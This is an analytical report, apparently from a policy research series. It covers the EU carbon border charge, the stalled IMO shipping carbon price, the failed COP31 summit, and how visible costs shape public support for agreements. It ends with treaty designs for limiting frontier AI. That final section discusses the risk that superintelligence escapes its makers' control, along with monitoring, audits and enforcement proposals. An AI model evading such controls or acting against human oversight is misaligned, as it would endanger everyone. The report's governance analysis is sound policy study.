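The deduction for carbon prices paid abroad gives other governments a reason to introduce their own. The exporter pays either way, but with a domestic carbon price its own government keeps the money. India, Turkey and Brazil have passed laws for carbon markets since 2022, and China extended its market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, though these countries had other reasons too. The charge applies only to goods sold to Europe, so a Chinese company could sell Europe the steel from its cleanest plants and sell the rest at home.

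Large trading partners have objected to the charge. India regards it as a non-tariff barrier, according to *Kicking climate can down the road amid fears of another weak summit* (Dinakar, 2025). Russia filed a complaint at the WTO in May 2025, and China called the default values unfair and threatened to respond. Developing countries also argue that the charge makes them pay for a problem that rich countries mostly caused. They won a three-year dialogue on trade at the 2025 climate summit in Brazil, according to C2ES (2026), an American research group.

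Some countries have sought special treatment. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, the European Union promised to work on "additional flexibilities" after the Americans raised concerns about their smaller companies. As part of its January 2026 trade deal with the European Union, India then secured a promise that it would get any flexibility granted to another country. A concession to the United States could therefore spread to India, much as the nuclear suppliers' exception for India made it harder to object to China's reactor sales to Pakistan. The law itself exempts countries such as Norway and Switzerland, but these countries belong to the European carbon market or have linked their own markets to it.

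The European Union could impose its carbon charge on imports without anyone's permission because foreign companies want to sell in its market. This is the best evidence so far that a strong economy can put a price on emissions outside its borders. But the first charges are small, and the Union has not yet shown that it will keep them when they triple.

### Sanctions against a carbon price on shipping

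International shipping produces almost 3% of the world's greenhouse gases, much of it on the high seas, where no single country is responsible. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that wrote the rules on oil tankers, has 176 members with one vote each. In April 2025 they provisionally approved the Net-Zero Framework, which would charge large ships for using dirty fuel.

Zaritsky and Patrick (2026) explain in *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* that the framework sets a lower and a higher standard for clean fuel, and both get stricter each year. Ships that miss the higher standard pay a fee on the shortfall, and ships that also miss the lower one pay more. The money goes into an IMO fund that rewards the cleanest ships and helps poorer countries.

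Under the April 2025 draft, fuel in 2028 would have to be 4% cleaner than the 2008 average to meet the lower standard and 17% cleaner to meet the higher one. Take a ship that emits 10,000 tonnes a year and burns fuel no cleaner than that average. It would pay $380 a tonne on the first 4% and $100 a tonne on the next 13%:

400 × 380 + 1,300 × 100 = $282,000.

That is about $28 for each tonne it emits, and the bill would grow as the standards rose.

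American diplomats walked out of the April talks and threatened "reciprocal measures" against countries that backed the plan. Sixty-three delegations voted for it anyway. In August four members of Trump's cabinet warned the other governments in a *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate" (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025). In October, a week before the vote on final adoption, American officials named the measures they were considering: closing American ports to ships from countries that supported the plan, charging those ships extra fees, restricting visas and imposing sanctions on officials (Shakil and Baertlein, Reuters, 2025).

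Zaritsky and Patrick think this reaction was mainly an objection to an international body collecting and spending the money. The cost to Americans does not explain it, since one estimate puts that cost at about $15 a person a year by 2030. The United States is also the largest exporter of liquefied natural gas and wants the rules to count the gas as a cleaner fuel.

The meeting never voted on the framework. On 17 October 2025 Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year*. The motion would have failed if four of its supporters had voted against it. Russia and the big oil exporters supported it, most EU countries opposed it, and Greece and Cyprus, which have large merchant fleets, abstained. Reccessary's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero*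 notes that China, India and Kenya approved the framework in April but backed the delay in October.

Many delegates blamed the American threats. Threats can defeat a plan that most countries want. Suppose the framework is worth 10 to a small state, but its vote has only a 5% chance of deciding the result, so the expected gain from voting yes is 0.5. If the state fears a 50% chance that it will lose 2 to an American penalty for voting yes, its expected loss is 1, and it does better to abstain. If enough states reason this way, the plan fails.

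It is unclear how many states changed their votes because of the threats. Saudi Arabia and other oil producers opposed a carbon price anyway, and a government could support a delay without opposing the plan. The framework might also have failed if it had come to a vote. Adoption needed a two-thirds majority, according to ENGINE's *IMO Net-Zero Framework vote delayed by one year after chaos session*. That would have been 71 votes if 106 states had voted, as they did on the adjournment.

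Even a two-thirds majority might not have been enough, because governments with more than half of the world's registered shipping tonnage can overturn such a decision by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*. Much of that tonnage is registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands. All three were among the countries the United States threatened, according to a Financial Times report cited in Blueconomy's *Shipping, l'Imo rinvia ancora la tassa globale sulle emissioni delle navi*. A strong state could therefore hope to stop the plan by threatening a few small ones.

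The framework survived talks in September 2026 largely intact (Schuler, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, 2026). In November a majority of the states that spoke still supported its main design, according to a University College London summary in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). But the IMO's environment committee, which met from 30 November to 4 December, did not reconvene the session that could have adopted it. Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, feared that forcing a decision would make the rules harder to put into practice.

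Members instead agreed on an outline for a new legal text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline is weaker than the 2025 framework. If members approve a text in April, they could adopt it that October. The rules would come into force in 2029, two years later than first planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030, according to Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026).

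Countries still disagree about the form of the charge. The United States has proposed a voluntary reward scheme that would include natural gas. Saudi Arabia would let shipowners invest directly in projects that cut emissions, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*. Tuvalu, a low-lying Pacific state, has threatened to go to the International Court of Justice, but it would face the same jurisdictional problems there.

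Despite American pressure, the European Union already makes ships that use its ports pay for emissions, and from 2027 they must hold allowances for all the emissions covered. The pressure did stop, or at least delay, a worldwide charge on shipping emissions that needed the votes of many smaller states. The United States threatened trade penalties to keep countries out of that agreement, similar to those Nordhaus proposed for bringing countries into a climate agreement.

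### The Antalya summit

Turkey hosted the annual UN climate conference, COP31, in Antalya, and Australia led the negotiations. The conference opened on 9 November 2026, three weeks before the IMO committee met, and ended on 22 November, two days late. It produced no cover decision, the general statement of what governments have agreed and plan to do next. It was the first of these conferences to end without one since Copenhagen in 2009, according to Hindustan Times' *No deal*.

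The proposed text, the Antalya Pact, acknowledged that warming would soon exceed 1.5°C. It also aimed to raise electricity's share of the world's energy use to 35% by 2035 and vastly expand carbon capture, according to *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026). It did not mention fossil fuels, although governments had agreed in 2023 to move away from them.

| Countries | What they blocked or resisted |
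|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, other Arab states and Russia | Wording on moving away from fossil fuels |
| Saudi Arabia and Russia | A separate decision on the programme for cutting emissions faster |
| European Union, United Kingdom, Norway, Panama, Belize, Marshall Islands and Vanuatu | The final text, because it left out fossil fuels |
| European Union, United Kingdom and Japan | New commitments to pay for climate action in poorer countries |
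| India and China | Accepted the final text despite reservations |
| United States | Absent |

Accounts differ on who was responsible. The EU's negotiators said they could not endorse a text that ignored the main cause of climate change. According to Hindustan Times, more than 130 countries wanted the text to repeat the 2023 commitment. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) dispute that figure in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. Writing for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, they say that groups with more than 100 members did not support a roadmap for the transition, and they blame the EU for insisting on one.

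Unnamed officials from the Turkish presidency gave a third version, reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. They said Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, but the EU then objected to the provisions on trade. The officials had an interest in defending their compromise, and the EU's stated reasons were that the text did not mention fossil fuels and weakened earlier commitments. But the EU's border charge was one of the trade measures that developing countries had complained about.

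Money also caused conflict. Dinakar (2026) reports in *EU, Russia and Arab states derail COP31 talks* that the EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, had called talks on new climate finance "dead in the water" before many delegates arrived. Poorer countries could reasonably ask how they were supposed to replace coal and oil without new finance.

The conference could not settle the dispute by voting, because members of the climate convention have never agreed on voting rules. Chairs have occasionally declared consensus over one country's objection, such as Bolivia's in 2010 and Russia's in 2012. Overruling the EU's 27 members and several island states would have been much harder.

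Governments did adopt 46 other decisions, according to Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper. They moved a fund for adapting to climate change fully under the Paris Agreement, set rules for two years of work on climate finance, extended a programme to help workers and communities affected by the change to clean energy, and agreed guidance on international carbon markets. The programme on cutting emissions faster, which most directly concerns the largest emitters, goes back on the agenda for the next summit, in Addis Ababa in November 2027.

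The Antalya Pact would not have legally bound any country to cut its emissions. That is partly why China and India were willing to accept it, and the United States would have been free to ignore it. Its failure therefore changes little directly. The Paris Agreement and earlier decisions, including the 2023 commitment on fossil fuels, remain in force.

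## How visible costs affect public support

North Korea is the only country to have announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas Canada left the Kyoto Protocol and the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. One explanation is that voters notice what climate policy costs them. A carbon price raises the prices they see at petrol stations and on heating bills. By contrast, voters in Brazil or Japan get no bill for their country's decision not to build nuclear weapons, and Americans pay for inspections abroad through general taxes. Economists use the term "salience" for how readily people notice a cost and trace it to the policy that caused it. If this explanation is right, governments should find it easier to keep agreements whose costs are hard to see, even when those costs are large.

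### Concentrated, diffuse and visible costs

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall heavily on a few people or lightly on many. A small group that stands to lose a lot has reason to hire lobbyists and follow every vote, while people who each lose a little usually do nothing. Wilson therefore expected policies with concentrated costs and diffuse benefits, such as pollution limits on a single industry, to be the hardest to pass. These tend to pass only after a scandal or disaster, or when a determined advocate takes them up.

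Drivers often fiercely resist a carbon tax on petrol even though each of them pays only a little, so it matters whether people can see a cost as well as how widely it is spread.

| Policy | Who pays | How ordinary people notice the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up nuclear weapons | Mainly weapons laboratories and armed forces | They hardly do |
| Carbon tax on petrol | Every driver, a little | On the price sign, every time they fill up |
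| Carbon price on factories and power stations | Firms first, then their customers | In electricity bills and shop prices, mixed with other costs |
| Limit on future AI systems | AI firms and investors at once, the public later | They would have to miss benefits they never had |

Burning a US gallon of petrol releases about 8.89 kg of carbon dioxide, or 0.00889 tonnes. A carbon price of $50 a tonne therefore adds:

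0.00889 × $50 = $0.44 a gallon.

A household that buys 800 gallons a year would pay about $355 more, before any rebate. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years, or about $710 a year per household if divided equally among roughly 133 million households. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because many Americans think the arsenal is worth the money and richer households pay more of the tax. But few people could say what their share of the arsenal costs, while most drivers would soon notice an extra 44 cents a gallon.

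### Tolls, agreements and rebates

Electronic road tolls provide the cleanest evidence that visibility itself matters. Drivers who pay cash hand over money at every booth, while an electronic tag deducts the toll automatically. For *E-ZTax* (2009), the economist Amy Finkelstein collected the toll histories of 123 American roads, bridges and tunnels. In one of her surveys, 62% of drivers who had paid electronically said they did not know what the toll was, compared with 2% of those who had paid cash.

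Operators introduced the tags in different years, so Finkelstein could compare how tolls changed before and after. She estimated that once drivers had fully adopted the tags, tolls were 20% to 40% higher than they would otherwise have been. The electoral calendar also had less influence on the tolls operators set, as one would expect if fewer voters noticed them. Drivers were paying the same kind of charge for the same road, but in a different way. These tolls were only a few dollars, though, so the finding may not hold for a treaty that changes how a country heats its homes.

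In *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (2013), Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve showed about 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States pairs of imaginary climate agreements with randomly varied features. The cost ranged from 0.5% to 2.5% of national income, presented to Americans as $53 to $267 a month for an average household. Support fell steadily as the cost rose. It was higher when more countries took part and when countries that missed their targets faced a small penalty, so voters did not object to enforcement itself.

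Every participant in that experiment saw the price, so the experiment cannot show how much more people would accept if they did not notice the cost. It does suggest that people who endorse climate action in a general poll may change their minds once they see a specific price.

A visible payment back to households might make up for the visible costs of a carbon price. But in Canada and Switzerland, the two countries that had tried this, many people did not know they were getting a rebate, and those who did usually underestimated the amount. *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing* (Mildenberger et al., 2022) draws these findings from surveys of Swiss residents and of a group of Canadians who were surveyed five times, before and after Canada's carbon charge began in 2019. Canadians at the time received the rebate through their tax returns, and the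 Swiss received theirs as a discount on health insurance.

This fits the salience argument, since the charge was easier to see than the rebate. But Mildenberger and colleagues then told some participants the true amount of their rebate. This raised support only modestly in Switzerland and did not raise it in Canada, where people who learned the amount became more likely to think they were losing money overall. Canadian parties had been fighting over the charge for years, and many voters seem to have judged the rebate by which party had introduced it.

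### Protests and repeals

France's fuel taxes in 2018 included a carbon component of €44.60 a tonne, which the government planned to raise to €55 in January 2019. Together with a separate increase for diesel, this would have added about 3 cents to a litre of petrol and 6.5 cents to a litre of diesel. Rising oil prices had already made diesel much more expensive that year. On 17 November more than 280,000 people in yellow safety vests blocked roads and roundabouts across the country. Within three weeks the government cancelled the increase, and it then left the carbon rate at €44.60.

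Besides the price of fuel, the protesters were angry that the government had recently cut taxes on wealth. People in small towns without buses or trains felt that they were paying for the cut. Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre (2022), in *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, surveyed the French after the protests began and found that most rejected even a carbon tax whose proceeds would go back equally to every adult. Respondents overestimated what they would lose, and those who opposed the tax tended to disregard information that contradicted their beliefs.

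Canada's consumer carbon charge lasted six years and had reached 80 Canadian dollars a tonne by 2024, or about 17.6 cents on a litre of petrol. The government returned most of the money, and Parliament's budget officer calculated that most households received more than they paid in the charge itself. The opposition Conservatives nevertheless campaigned for years promising to "axe the tax". Mark Carney, a long-standing supporter of carbon pricing, became prime minister in March 2025 and set the consumer charge to zero from 1 April, four weeks before an election.

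Carney kept the carbon price on large industrial emitters, which almost no voter sees on a receipt. His decision fits the argument that visible costs reduce public support, but the industrial system also costs less per tonne emitted because companies pay only for emissions above a benchmark.

The public sometimes notices the cost of a charge on industry. Australia's carbon price of 2012 fell mainly on a few hundred large companies and exempted petrol for private cars. The opposition leader, Tony Abbott, blamed it for higher electricity bills, won the 2013 election and repealed it the following year. In the American state of Washington, a limit on emissions raised petrol prices from 2023. Opponents called it a hidden petrol tax and forced a referendum in 2024, but 62% of voters chose to keep the limit. By then the state was spending the proceeds on things residents could see, including public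 transport and credits on electricity bills.

### Total cost, benefits and lobbying

The size of a cost may affect public support more than its visibility. Most countries save money by not building nuclear weapons, so their voters have little cost to notice. Replacing coal, oil and gas is expensive at first, and no method of payment can hide the whole expense. Bechtel and Scheve's results support this explanation, because people who could see every price still preferred the cheaper agreements. Policies with visible costs can also last. Sweden has taxed carbon since 1991 and now charges well over $100 a tonne, but it introduced the tax as part of a reform that also cut income taxes.

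Nuclear and climate agreements also differ in who benefits. A country that gives up nuclear weapons gains directly if its neighbours do the same, whereas a driver who pays a carbon tax receives only a tiny share of the benefit, because most of it goes to people in other countries or not yet born. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2025), in *Fighting Climate Change*, surveyed more than 40,000 people in 20 countries and found that support depended most on whether people believed a policy would reduce emissions, hurt poorer households, or leave their own household worse off. Short videos explaining how the policies worked and whom they affected raised support, while a video about the damage from climate change had much less effect.

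In the richer countries in that survey, about 57% supported a programme of green infrastructure, compared with about 37% for a carbon tax that returned the money as cash. Government borrowing would have paid for the infrastructure, so its cost was harder to see, but its benefits were also easier to picture. The survey cannot separate these two explanations for the higher support.

Industry lobbying explains some decisions that costs to voters cannot. The US Senate opposed the kind of agreement that became Kyoto before it had cost drivers anything, and the US government later fought a carbon price on shipping whose cost few Americans would have noticed. In both cases exporters and energy companies had much more at stake than the average voter, as Wilson would have expected.

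Lobbying explains the French and Canadian cases less well. No industry organised the yellow vests, and if Canadian companies had made the decision, Carney would more likely have scrapped the industrial charge than the consumer one. The evidence suggests that visibility changes how much of a given cost voters will tolerate. But visibility probably explains less of the gap between nuclear and climate agreements than the fact that giving up fossil fuels costs most countries more than giving up the bomb.

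### When nuclear enforcement reached the petrol pump

The war with Iran in 2026 made the cost of nuclear enforcement visible too. After the American and Israeli attack of 28 February, Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's oil supply passes. The average American petrol price rose from $2.98 a gallon at the end of February to $3.90 a month later, according to figures in The Western Journal's *Gallup Poll* (2026). A carbon price of a little over $100 a tonne would have raised the petrol price by the same amount.

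At first people did not react much. In a Gallup poll taken between 2 and 18 March, 35% worried a great deal about the price and supply of energy, the same share as a year earlier. Worry had risen by eight points among Democrats and fallen by ten among Republicans, although both were paying the same prices, The Western Journal reports. By 19 March, however, 55% of Americans in a Reuters survey said fuel prices had hurt their household finances at least somewhat, according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2026).

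Complaints grew more serious as the war continued. In June, 67% of respondents told Gallup that fuel costs had caused their families hardship, and 69% in a CBS News poll said the war had not been worthwhile, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Gets Big Midterm Warning in Devastating Survey*. In another poll, reported in KJLH's *After months of war with Iran*, 44% said they had cut back on driving and 61% said going to war had been a mistake. Hallas (2026) writes in *Majority of Republicans consider voting against party over gas prices* that petrol in July still cost a dollar a gallon more than a year earlier, but that many voters thought it had risen even more.

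The Daily Beast also cites an estimate by the research firm Moody's Analytics that higher fuel prices had cost American consumers $100 billion, or nearly $750 per household. The war's $48.3 billion in military spending by November comes to about $360 per household. Voters complained about fuel prices, which fits the salience argument, but fuel was also the larger of the two costs, and Americans had many other reasons to oppose the war.

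Voters still cared about preventing an Iranian bomb. In a March survey by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, about two thirds of respondents called this an extremely or very important goal, and just as many said the same about keeping oil and gas prices from rising. Voters do not have to choose between these goals when enforcement has no cost they can see.

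Public anger did not quickly end the war. President Trump ordered new attacks in July, when 72% of likely voters were concerned that the conflict would raise petrol prices, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Gas Prices Big Concern as Iran War Resumes* (2026). In September he called more expensive fuel an "inexpensive price to pay", according to PBS News' *Rising gas prices frustrate voters* (2026). The American constitution bars him from another term, so he had less to fear from voters than most leaders do.

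### Who would notice limits on AI

An agreement to limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, would at first take nothing away from the public, because people would keep the assistants they already use. They might lose a medicine that a later system would have helped to discover, but they would not know which medicine they had lost. AI companies and their investors would notice their losses at once, because they have already paid for chips and data centres expecting to sell better systems.

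Limits on AI are the difficult combination in Wilson's scheme, with costs for a few firms and benefits for everyone. The scheme predicts that voters will favour limits in a general way while the firms fight them hard. The firms have not quite followed this pattern, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that even some leaders of frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. This may be because a company loses much less from a limit that also binds its competitors.

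Voters fit the prediction better. In an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too quickly". About eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found a similar share, 63%, in February, so the September result was not a reaction to one month's news.

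These questions do not ask people to give anything up. Support for slowing down depends a good deal on whether the question mentions a cost:

- In December 2025 Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China. Eight in ten chose careful development.
- In September 2026 a Politico poll asked whether slowing down would be acceptable even if the United States might fall behind. Americans were split, although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, according to Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*.
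- The same polling project asked people in six countries whether to pause work on more powerful systems or continue it for the sake of large benefits. Between 45% and 51% in each country preferred a pause and between 31% and 40% preferred to continue, according to the Ukrainian news site Irtafax. Among Americans who had voted for Trump, the figures were 44% and 40%.

People answering the first question could choose caution without accepting that their country might fall behind. The other two questions attach a loss to caution, and support is much lower. The polls are nine months apart and sampled different groups, so wording may not explain the whole difference. The wording of campaigners' surveys needs the same scrutiny. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which advocates a halt to the most advanced systems, found just under two thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove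 that AI is safe. A pause on those terms sounds temporary, and the question leaves out its drawbacks.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll of 2,051 adults, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Most also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. The United States would struggle to do both alone, so some people who oppose a national slowdown might accept one that China joined. None of these polls tested that possibility, and none included a cost in dollars, which Bechtel and Scheve did include for climate agreements.

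### As people come to rely on AI

Americans' use of AI grew quickly in 2025. Between April and November, the share who used it every day in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21%, and the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Daily use at work rose from 15% to 23%.

As more people use AI, they could begin to notice the cost of an agreement, depending on what it restricts. A ban on training larger systems would not affect existing services, but a limit on the computing power available to those services could make them slower or more expensive. If a hypothetical $20 monthly subscription rose to $30, a user would pay $120 more a year and see the increase on every bill. People also tend to resent losing something they have more than missing an equal gain, so governments have a reason to agree on limits before the public depends on what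 those limits restrict.

It is less clear that people who rely on AI will oppose limits on it. Polling described in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* found that the heaviest users were more optimistic about AI, but this may be because optimists use it more. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that Americans were using AI more while their opinion of it got worse, and Gallup (2026) describes the same pattern among the youngest adults. Even among people who expect AI to have a very positive effect, 43% say the government has done too little to regulate it, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

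For now, voters mostly notice the costs of AI itself. In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. YouGov (2026) found that many Americans are also uncomfortable with data centres near their homes. Politicians who want limits can therefore point to a threatened job or a building site, while their opponents have to argue from future benefits.

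But an international agreement on the most dangerous future systems might do little about either complaint. Existing systems could keep replacing workers, and the data centres that run them would still need electricity. Voters who supported an agreement for those reasons could lose interest if their jobs and bills did not improve.

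## Who would be exempt from an agreement on advanced AI

Which countries an agreement on the most dangerous AI systems should bind depends on where the danger comes from. If the main danger is that weaker states, terrorists or criminals might get a dangerous capability, such as expert help in designing a biological weapon, the leading states can keep the capability and deny it to others, as they do with nuclear weapons. If the danger comes from the most advanced systems, whoever builds them, exempting the leading states would leave the main source of danger unrestricted, much as the Kyoto Protocol left the two largest emitters without caps.

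### Like nuclear weapons or like emissions?

Fears about the most advanced AI mostly concern artificial superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task. Nobody has built it, and experts disagree about whether its makers could control it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that its makers probably could not, because developers train AI systems automatically and cannot simply write in the goals they want. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything.

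It may be more useful to ask whether the danger fades as the technology improves than which danger is larger. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that nuclear weapons had diminishing returns. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive an attack and strike back, another thousand warheads added little, so they could stop racing. The same might happen with AI if developers learn to make one class of systems safe and gain little by going beyond it. But if a riskier system always offers a worthwhile advantage, the leaders in AI will keep taking risks.

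The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe in 20 years if each state with advanced AI projects has a 2% chance of causing one in the first year and the risks are independent. The 2% figure is invented.

| | Two states | Ten states |
|---|---|---|
| The risk stays at 2% a year | 55% | 98% |
| The risk halves every year | 8% | 33% |

Keeping the technology to two states helps whether or not the risk fades. It may be enough if the risk fades, but otherwise the two exempt states are more likely than not to cause the disaster themselves.

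Both dangers may also be present at once, because AI spreads more easily than bombs. A stolen AI model, unlike a warhead, can be copied, and running it takes far less equipment than training it. According to Scher and colleagues, if past trends continue, the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability will fall to a third each year. After five years it would be 1/243 of what it was, so many other states might be able to build a system that only two could build today. An exemption for the leading states would therefore let them go on developing the capabilities that the ban was meant to keep from everyone else.

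An agreement that bound only the leading countries would not work for long either. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They conclude that a halt has to cover every country.

This problem is easier than climate change in one respect. A country that burns coal suffers only part of the damage, whereas a country that loses control of a superintelligent system could lose everything. A government that believes this danger is real therefore has a strong selfish reason for restraint.

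### Keeping AI to a few states, or to one organisation

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the name "NPT+" for an agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under it, the states that already have advanced AI would keep it from others, agree among themselves on how to use it, and compensate countries that go without. For example, they might let those countries use the systems over the internet without holding the models or the chips.

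Powerful states would accept an agreement that limits only other states more readily than one that limits them too. It would also need less inspection, since tracking goods that cross borders is less intrusive than watching what a government does at home. Cheating would matter less, because the tenth state to get a powerful weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first.

But the enforcers might lose interest, because their companies want to sell to the excluded countries and their governments want to favour friends. After the Cold War, the strict Western system of export controls on the Soviet bloc gave way to the much looser Wassenaar Arrangement. NPT+ would also divide the world into "haves" and "have-nots", and Emery-Xu and colleagues see no way to avoid this if only some states are allowed to hold the technology. Countries have made the same complaint about the NPT, and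 it might be harder to manage for AI. Most countries lose little income by giving up the bomb, but if ordinary businesses need the same chips as dangerous AI projects, restricting the chips could be very expensive.

The second design is an international monopoly, in which a single organisation would control the most advanced AI and no state would have its own. Every large project outside the organisation would be forbidden, so inspectors would not have to judge which ones were acceptable. The idea comes from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, which proposed an international authority to control all uranium, down to the mines. The version that the United States took to the UN that year would have abolished the veto over punishing violators but let the Americans keep their bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed.

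An AI monopoly would raise the same question of who gives up what first, and whoever captured the organisation running it would have enormous power. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest requiring electronic keys held by several major powers for large training runs, or putting the organisation's computers where any of those powers could easily destroy them. The great powers would then restrain the monopoly, but weaker states would have no such protection.

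A third approach, in which the great powers limit themselves, has little historical support. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which the great powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. They gave up biological weapons when they had nuclear ones, and they limited missile defences that did not yet work well. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 comes closest to a counterexample, because it capped the size and guns of future battleships. But it left the navies large fleets, and it lapsed in 1936 after Japan gave notice.

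### A ban that binds the leaders

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft agreement would stop all countries, including the United States and China, from training more capable general-purpose systems. It measures training in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations involved.

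| Training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed only with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the maximum. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft.

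Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second. If 16 of them run at half that speed, the time they need to reach the ban's threshold is:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.5) = about 126 million seconds, or four years.

An unmonitored group of 16 chips is therefore too slow to be an immediate threat. But if training methods kept improving at the past rate, after four years reaching the same ability would take 1/81 of the computation, and the 16 chips could do it in 18 days. This is why the draft also bans research into more efficient training, though Scher and colleagues admit that such a ban is normally a bad idea.

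The draft exempts no class of states, but it gives some states privileges. People could keep using existing AI, so countries whose companies have already trained models above the limit would keep them, while other countries could not build their own. This is a little like the NPT's cut-off date of 1967. The United States and China would also run the agreement through an executive council that decides unanimously, so either could block a surprise inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had broken the rules. In return, each would accept the other's inspectors at its monitored training runs and could use its own intelligence agencies to investigate the other.

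Another version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on superintelligence. The draft gives the five permanent members of the Security Council guaranteed seats on a 15-member council, but no veto. Most decisions need only a majority, so the council could find against any of the five. The great powers would probably prefer the MIRI version for that reason.

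Both drafts treat non-members much more harshly than the NPT does. India never joined the NPT, so the treaty did not forbid it to build a bomb. Under either AI draft, a country that stayed out and tried to build superintelligence could face sanctions, frozen assets and travel bans. If those failed or there was no time for them, members could use cyberattacks or military force against its facilities. In the book's version, only members may run large groups of AI chips, and members would normally refuse to sell chips or chip-making machines to anyone else.

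The drafts try to restrain the members that enforce them. Members that attack must publish their reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop once the dangerous work has stopped. The book's version also forbids them to use an attack as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government. But the council reviews an attack only afterwards, and what one member calls "credible evidence" could look like a pretext to another. The American case for invading Iraq, for example, rested on weapons that did not exist.

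In the book's version, members also promise not to retaliate against an attack that follows these rules. The promise would apply to China if the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, and vice versa. Neither government is likely to keep it. Force is a believable threat mainly against countries that cannot hit back, so in practice the strongest members would remain exempt from the harshest penalty, even though the agreement applies it to everyone.

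### Audits and threats of sabotage

Some proposals would let development continue under supervision. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a conditional treaty. Developers who use more than a set amount of computation to train a model would have to pass audits of their models, security and management. Britain, the United States, Japan and others have set up government AI safety institutes to test AI. Under the treaty, a network of these institutes could pause a project if it found the risk unacceptable.

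A national institute would struggle to stop its own country's leading company, because the institute belongs to a government that may want that company to win. Britain's institute has also said that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe, so it matters a great deal whether officials or developers carry the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues describe one view in which officials need tests convincing enough to justify a pause, and another in which developers must show that their systems are safe. With tests this weak, the first rule would in practice exempt the leading developers, who could carry on almost whatever they built, while the second could stop every developer.

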